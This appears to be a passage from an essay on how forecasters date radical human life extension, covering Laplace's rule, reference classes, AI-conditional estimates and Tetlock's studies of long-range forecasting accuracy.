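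Even the optimistic official projections include no new kinds of treatment. IHME also calculated what would happen if countries reduced known risks, such as polluted air, poor childhood nutrition, missed vaccinations, smoking and obesity. In the Office for National Statistics' most optimistic projection, death rates fall by 1.9% a year in the long run, less than a quarter of the pace needed for escape velocity. Official projections are therefore useful evidence of what would happen if past trends continued, but they don't estimate how likely a break from those trends is.

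Some institutions with money at stake think that is a mistake. Swiss Re, which insures other insurance companies, loses money on pensions if people live longer than it expects and on life insurance if they die sooner. Swiss Re's *The future of life expectancy* argues that beyond 20 years, past trends predict less well than a view that also considers medical advances and social change, because progress has come in waves as successive innovations spread through countries. This is sensible in principle, but forecasters still have to guess when the next wave will arrive and how large it will be.

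Metaculus forecasters also expect more centenarians than the US Census Bureau does. Metaculus' *What percentage of US residents will be aged 100 years or older* had a median of 0.27% for 2050 from 51 forecasters, about nine times today's share, while the Bureau projects about 0.1%. Everyone who will be 100 or older in 2050 is already at least 76, so the share would reach 0.27% only if death rates fall quickly among people who are old now.

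### The bet on a 150-year-old

In 2000, Austad bet Olshansky that by 2150 someone would have reached the age of 150 with their mind intact. Mccann's *Wanna Bet?* reports that they put $300 into a trust fund and expected interest and further contributions to bring it to $500 million by 2150. Without further contributions, that would require a return of about 10% a year for 150 years. At 7%, the fund would hold less than $8 million.

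Olshansky thought the record could rise to 130, but that 150 was far beyond anything medicine could do or was likely to do. In 2016, after Dong, Milholland and Vijg argued that human lifespan has a natural limit of about 115 years, he and his opponent each added $150, doubling the stake. The winner's descendants will collect the money.

Austad could win the bet long before 2150, but Olshansky can't win until then. The oldest living person, Ethel Caterham, turned 117 on 21 August 2026, according to Brown's *What Stops Us From Living to 200*. The earliest Austad could win is August 2059, when she would turn 150. Anyone who could win the bet for him is at least 25 now, and the youngest of them would have to pass Jeanne Calment's longevity record in the 2120s.

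The result of Austad and Olshansky's bet would not show how much average life expectancy had changed. One person could reach 150 while the average stayed near 90, if a few rich patients received an expensive treatment. The average could also rise to 115 without anyone reaching 150 by the deadline. Because the stakes are equal, the bet shows only that Austad puts the chance of someone reaching 150 by then above 50% and Olshansky puts it below. Metaculus' 28% is closer to Olshansky's view, although a sceptic who expected no change in ageing would put the chance near zero.

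### Questions that can be scored soon

A few questions will be answered within years. Metaculus' *When will the US life expectancy at birth exceed 78.8?* (2023) used the 2019 level as its threshold. Its 19 forecasters had a median of July 2029 and gave only a 25% chance of a date before September 2026, but the official figure for 2024 was 79.0. They had been too pessimistic about how fast Americans would recover from the pandemic and the wave of drug deaths, whereas forecasts about ageing are usually too optimistic. With so few forecasters, this question is weak evidence about Metaculus as a whole.

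Other near-term forecasts on Metaculus are cautious. In June 2026, 45 forecasters gave a 5% chance that by 2030 a systematic review would show that supplements such as nicotinamide riboside lengthen human life by at least 5%. Another 24 gave a 12% chance that regulators would approve a test of how a person is ageing by 2030. A year earlier, forecasters gave a 20% chance that by 2032 an FDA-approved treatment would reverse a person's biological age by at least ten years, far more than the three or four months in the Swiss omega-3 trial.

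## How forecasters reach different dates from the same facts

Forecasters who try to date life extension have to decide which past cases resemble it. They call this set a reference class, and a forecast based on its record is an outside view. An inside view starts from the details of the case itself, such as what rapamycin does in mice. Two forecasters can accept the same figures about death rates, mice and drug trials and still give dates decades apart because they chose different reference classes.

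### Which past cases to count

An actuary would look at death rates. Life expectancy in the leading countries has lately risen by about two months a year, which would add about seven years by 2066. Even the faster pace that Oeppen and Vaupel found since 1840 would add only about ten years. Forecasters can't tell from past death rates when a drug that slows ageing will arrive, and those who rely on these rates alone will expect no radical life extension this century.

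A drug developer would forecast from the record of candidate drugs. Based on that record, a compound that first slows ageing in mice in 2026 would be approved around 2044 if it succeeded, but its chance of approval is only about 1 in 30 and the gain in lifespan would be modest.

Past medical campaigns can support either fast or slow forecasts. The World Health Organization stepped up its campaign against smallpox in 1967, and the last natural case occurred ten years later. Cancer has been much harder. *Lifetime and world-time in accelerated medicine* (Wiesing, 2025) lists dates by which people promised to defeat it. An American campaign that began in 1969 aimed for 1976, a leading official told the US Senate in 2005 that cancer would be defeated by 2015, and Microsoft set a target of 2026.

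Wiesing treats the rising number of cancer deaths worldwide as a sign of failure, but that number is rising partly because more people reach old age. The age-adjusted cancer death rate in the United States has fallen by about a third since 1991. If ageing research cut death rates by a third at every adult age, the average life would lengthen by about 4.7 years under the Gompertz law.

A forecaster in 1967 could have seen that smallpox would be easier to defeat than cancer. Doctors had used a smallpox vaccine since 1796, the virus infected only people, and the rash made cases easy to find. Nobody had a general treatment for cancer. AIDS falls in between. Doctors had no treatment when scientists identified the virus in 1983, but they had a single cause to attack, and effective drug combinations arrived in 1996. Ageing has many disputed causes and no proven treatment in people, so it looks more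 like cancer than like smallpox or AIDS.

Optimists prefer to compare ageing with technologies that took off suddenly. Wilbur Wright recalled telling his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, but the brothers flew in 1903, and two pilots crossed the Atlantic nonstop in 1919. The wave of AI proofs in 2026 came just as abruptly. However, people can add a technology to this group only after it has taken off. Fusion power once seemed as promising as any other technology, but physicists have worked on it since the 1950s and nobody has built a commercial fusion power station. Forecasters can use the group to estimate how fast progress can be after a breakthrough, but not when a breakthrough will come.

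### Counting the years of failure

Another approach ignores similar cases and uses only the fact that nobody has yet succeeded. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for this in the eighteenth century. Suppose that each year has the same unknown chance of success, and that before the first attempt every value of that chance from 0 to 1 seems equally likely. After n years of failure, the chance of failing again next year is (n+1)/(n+2). The chance for the year after that is (n+2)/(n+3), and so on. When these fractions are multiplied together, most of the terms cancel, and the chance of at least one success in the next m years is

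1 − (n+1)/(n+m+1)

Forecasters can defend starting the count of failed years in 1900, 1964 or 1990, and each choice gives a different chance of controlling ageing in the next 40 years. RAND's panel put the control of ageing on its list in 1964, 62 years ago, and counting from then gives a chance of 1 − 63/103, or about 39%. Counting from 1900 gives 24%, because the rule then includes 126 years of failure. Counting from 1990, when biologists had just begun to find genes that control how long worms live, gives 52%.

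A worse problem than the starting year is that the rule always gives a 50% chance of success in the first year. Davidson (2021) pointed this out in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, which applied the rule to the arrival of AI that can match people at virtually any mental task. A forecaster who used it in 1964 would have put the chance of controlling ageing at 50% within a year and 98% by now.

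Davidson replaced the 50% with a lower figure based on other ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. He favoured a first-year chance between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, with a central estimate of 1 in 300. If the first-year chance is 1 in X, the chance of success in the next m years after n years without success is m/(X+n+m−1). Laplace's rule is the case where X is 2. The table applies this formula to ageing for the 40 years to 2066.

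| Counting from | 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 1 in 100 | 1 in 300 | 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 24% | 15% | 9% | 3% |
| 1964 | 39% | 20% | 10% | 4% |
| 1990 | 52% | 23% | 11% | 4% |

With a first-year chance of 1 in 300, the starting year makes little difference. The result then depends on the choice of first-year chance, which is a judgement about how hard the problem looked before anyone tried to solve it. Davidson's range is for AI, and a forecaster who thinks ageing was the harder problem should use a lower range.

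Laplace's rule also assumes that success is possible, and its forecast depends so heavily on that assumption that it is not worth much. Suppose a forecaster in 1964 had given a 20% chance that nobody could ever control ageing, and had otherwise trusted the rule. The rule gave only a 1.6% chance of 62 years of failure, so those failures would have raised the 20% to 94% and cut the forecast for the next 40 years from 39% to 2%. The same doubt lowers the forecast based on 1 in 300 only from 10% to 8%.

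Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, also found that the rule's forecast depends on how time is divided into trials. They give the example of two seismologists who have seen no earthquakes for a decade. One counts the decade as a single trial and gives a 67% chance of another quiet decade, while the other counts ten yearly trials and gets 52%. Sevilla and Erdil's version avoids this by giving a chance of 1/(1 + t/T) that nothing happens in the next t years after T years without a success. For ageing since 1964 it gives 39% again, because the unit hardly matters over such a long record. They warn that their rule, like Laplace's, gives too high a chance of early success when there are good reasons to expect a long wait.

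It may also be better to count research than years, since far more people study ageing now than in 1964. Davidson counted researchers' work instead of calendar years, which doubled his central estimate for AI by 2036 from 4% to 8%. Suppose that research on ageing has grown by 5% a year since before 1900 and will keep doing so. The next 40 years would then contain at least six times as much research as has been done so far. Using research instead of time in Sevilla and Erdil's formula gives an 86% chance of success if the count starts in 1900 or 1964, and 88% if it starts in 1990. The starting year makes little difference because most of the research is recent.

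This result assumes that doubling the research doubles the chance of success, but the history of drug development suggests otherwise. Eroom's law describes decades in which companies spent more and more without winning more approvals a year, so total approvals tracked the time that had passed much more closely than the money spent. Forecasters who expect AI to do the equivalent of a century's research in a decade must assume that its work won't follow this pattern.

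### Forecasts that depend on AI

Many forecasters now consider separately what would happen with and without transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The table uses illustrative inputs to show how an optimist and a sceptic might do this for treatments that add at least 20 years to average lifespan by 2066.

| | Optimist | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
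| Chance of transformative AI in time to matter | 70% | 30% |
| Chance of success with it | 60% | 20% |
| Chance of success without it | 5% | 3% |
| Overall chance | 44% | 8% |

The optimist's total is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.05, or 44%, and the sceptic's is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.03, or 8%. Their disagreement about the chance of success with AI affects these totals most. If the sceptic accepted the optimist's 60% for it, the sceptic's total would rise to 20%, whereas accepting the optimist's 70% for AI would raise it only to 15%. Likewise, the optimist's total would fall to 16% with the sceptic's figure for success with AI, but only to 22% with the sceptic's figure for AI. Swapping their figures for success without AI would barely change either total.

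The most important input is therefore whether advanced AI could solve ageing in time, a question that neither AI researchers nor biologists can answer alone. Suppose it depends on three steps: AI finds a treatment, the treatment gets through trials, and it works in people who are already middle-aged. A forecaster who gives each step an 84% chance gets about 60% overall, while one who gives each step 58% gets about 20%, even though the two might describe any single step in similar words.

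Differences in probability become much larger when people convert them into dates. If the chance of success kept accumulating at the same yearly rate after 2066, the optimist's median date would be about 2075 and the sceptic's in the 2350s.

Breaking a question into steps tends to lower the estimated probability, because people rarely think of every route to success. In July 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander asked a specialised AI forecasting system how likely it was that Americans' colds would be halved by 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that the system answered 7% after five minutes, reasoning that the biology, the trials and public adoption would all have to go well. A second system gave 8.8%, and a skilled human forecaster gave 5% to 10%. The agreement is reassuring about the method but isn't evidence that the answer is right, since nobody has scored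 such systems on medical questions 14 years ahead. The first system also called the target an extraordinarily high bar "without transformative AI acceleration", so its forecast depended partly on a scenario, such acceleration, that it had treated as unlikely.

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. But they did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. He also distinguishes conditional forecasts from causal ones. A world that builds transformative AI early may also be richer and spend more on medicine, so the 60% in the example may include benefits that AI did not cause. This distinction matters a lot to someone deciding whether to speed AI up, but someone who only wants a date can use the conditional figure.

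### How well people forecast decades ahead

Nobody can score a forecast for 2066 yet, so the best available evidence is how accurate other long-range forecasts have been. Muehlhauser (2019) reviewed past forecasting exercises for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* and concluded that it is difficult to learn much from them. Few forecasters gave probabilities, and hardly anyone recorded what a simple method, such as extending a trend, would have predicted at the time.

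Many forecasts were also too vague to score. One of Muehlhauser's examples is the RAND panel's forecast of general immunisation against bacteria and viruses. The panel could have meant a universal vaccine, which does not exist, or the wide use of vaccines against several common diseases, which doctors achieved long ago. A forecast that ageing will be "under control" is vague in the same way.

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, ran one of the few long-term forecasting tests with precise questions. In 1988 and 1997, he asked participants for the chance that each of about 20 countries would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, participants also did this for 40 possible border changes and breakaways. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored the forecasts in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables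 in world politics*, after the last of them came due in 2022.

Specialists in nuclear weapons did clearly better on the nuclear questions than other well-educated forecasters, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057 (lower is better). They also beat a method that gave every country the true average rate of change, which nobody could have known beforehand. Their advantage grew the further ahead they forecast, according to a follow-up article, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.97 at identifying which countries would acquire nuclear weapons within 25 years, while generalists scored 0.89. But specialists in border disputes did no better than anyone else.

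*Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes* (2023), a commentary on the study, suggests that expertise helped with nuclear weapons because the subject is so technical. By the same reasoning, biologists might forecast research on ageing better than outsiders. But biologists face a different and harder question, because nobody has yet slowed human ageing with a drug. By 1988 several countries had already built nuclear weapons, and the specialists only had to judge which others would follow.

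The study was also small, and its questions were rather easy. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, they spent about a minute on each country, and Tetlock deliberately asked about things that change slowly. Average life expectancy also changes slowly, so the results are a reason to trust demographers about its trend, but they give little support to anyone's date for a breakthrough.

A side question in the 1997 survey is a closer comparison for ageing, because it concerned something that had not happened since 1945. Participants estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years. Specialists in nuclear weapons gave an average of 11%, and the others 18%. None was used, so the specialists scored better. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that the specialists would have scored worse if one had been used.

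Similarly, in every decade that ends without a life-extension treatment, the forecaster who gave it the lowest chance gets the best score, whether or not a treatment is close. Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score for such events because it penalises overconfidence much more heavily than the Brier score does. If a treatment did arrive, a forecaster who had given it a 1% chance would have a Brier score of 0.98, not much worse than the 0.81 of one who had given it 10%. On the logarithmic score, their penalties would be 4.6 and 2.3, so the first forecaster's would be twice as large.

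People also find it hard to combine small probabilities over long periods. Someone who sees a 5% chance of a breakthrough in each decade should see about a 19% chance of one in the next 40 years. Tetlock and colleagues found that forecasters did raise their estimates for longer periods, but those who gave at least 10% for the first five years mostly didn't raise their estimates enough.

Debate does not quickly resolve such differences. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), specialists and generalists with excellent forecasting records discussed threats to humanity for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments. Neither group changed the other's views much. In ageing research, too, the evidence that would settle the disagreement is often years away.

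### Whether errors about AI carry over to medicine

Forecasters have recently been too pessimistic about AI, while forecasts that set dates for progress on ageing have usually been too optimistic. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments, underestimated progress the most. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous unsolved problem in mathematics in about 2054, but it did so in 2026. Todd had given a 7% chance of that happening by the end of 2027.

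This is a good reason to raise the chance of transformative AI, but in the worked example above, raising it from 30% to 70% raised the sceptic's estimate only from 8% to 15%. Todd's own results suggest caution about going further. AI improved faster than almost anyone expected, but most forecasters correctly expected it to have little effect on national income and employment by now.

A similar gap appeared in medicine. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because within five years AI would read scans better than they did. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks this as a miss, along with three of the four other predictions it has settled. The ledger picks the most publicized predictions, so its success rate means little. Programs did become good at reading many kinds of scan, but hospitals kept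 training radiologists.

Todd found that the leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. Developments they expected within six months typically took six to 18. If Amodei's compressed century of biology also took up to three times as long as he expects, it would end by about 2058 instead of 2038. Today's 40-year-olds would be 72 in 2058, so the advances would still come early enough to matter for people now in middle age. But Todd's rule comes from software that companies could test within months, and nothing shows that it holds for trials in which researchers wait for old people to fall ill.

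### Forecasts of rescue within one's own lifetime

Critics often accuse optimists of choosing dates early enough to save their own lives. In the late 1980s Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, noticed that colleagues who hoped to upload their minds into computers expected the technology to arrive around the end of their own lives. The writer Joel Garreau made a similar observation, and in 2007 the technology writer Kevin Kelly named the pattern the Maes–Garreau law. Wiesing makes a version of the charge against de Grey and Kurzweil, arguing that people console themselves for a short life by imagining that it will coincide with a new age for humanity. He offers examples but doesn't count how often forecasters do this.

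In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI and found no tendency for the dates to fall just before the predictor's expected death. More than a third of the predictors chose a date 15 to 25 years ahead. Such a date is soon enough to interest people but distant enough that it won't embarrass anyone for a while, and the forecaster's age has little to do with the choice.

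Nobody has done the same for ageing, but the forecasts allow a rough check. Kurzweil, born in 1948, fits the law well. Every date he has given since 2016 falls when he would be between 80 and 84. De Grey, born in 1963, would be 75 to 78 at his current date. But if forecasters chose dates in the hope of being saved themselves, younger forecasters should give later ones, because they can wait longer. Amodei was born in 1983, and his essays imply that lifespans could double between 2032 and 2038, when he would be about 50. Hassabis, born in 1976, talks of ending disease within about a decade. These four men were born up to 35 years apart, but their dates all fall within about ten years of one another.

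Four well-known optimists are a small and biased sample. The RAND panel is better evidence, because Gordon and Helmer did not choose its members for their views on ageing. Most of the panel expected treatment to control ageing to come too late for them. Their median date was 2020 or later, at least 56 years ahead, when a panellist who was 45 in 1964 would have been at least 101.

The charge may apply more to public debate than to individual forecasters. A biologist who expects a treatment in 2040 has more reason to found a company or give interviews about it than one who expects it in 2150. The best-known forecasts could therefore be too early on average even if every forecaster were honest. Funding has a similar effect. Many of the promises about cancer that Wiesing lists came from officials, companies and campaigners, and a date one to 20 years ahead suits a budget request whatever the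 speaker's age. The American target date for cancer, 1976, was the year of the country's bicentennial.

### Caution among experts

Optimists reply that experts cling to past limits because wrongly dismissing a breakthrough damages their reputation less than wrongly promising one. Demographers' past ceilings on life expectancy support this view, since those that Oeppen and Vaupel collected lasted an average of only five years. AI researchers also misjudged their own field when they expected a famous mathematical problem to remain unsolved until 2054.

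Specialists do not seem to be cautious in general. The doctors and scientists who forecast Alzheimer's treatments in 2001 were too hopeful, as were the experts who in 1977 named fourteen ways to control ageing by 2000. Tetlock and colleagues tested a third possibility, that specialists exaggerate dangers that make their own subject look important, but found that nuclear specialists raised false alarms less often than other forecasters. When the specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of getting nuclear weapons, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others.

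Experts have been too cautious when predicting limits and too hopeful when predicting that a particular breakthrough would arrive by a certain date. Both kinds of forecast require knowing what people will discover, because a limit holds only if nobody finds anything important, and a particular breakthrough requires one specific idea to work.

Reputation alone can't explain why experts reject particular plans. Austad signed the 2005 criticism of de Grey's programme five years after betting that somebody would live to 150.
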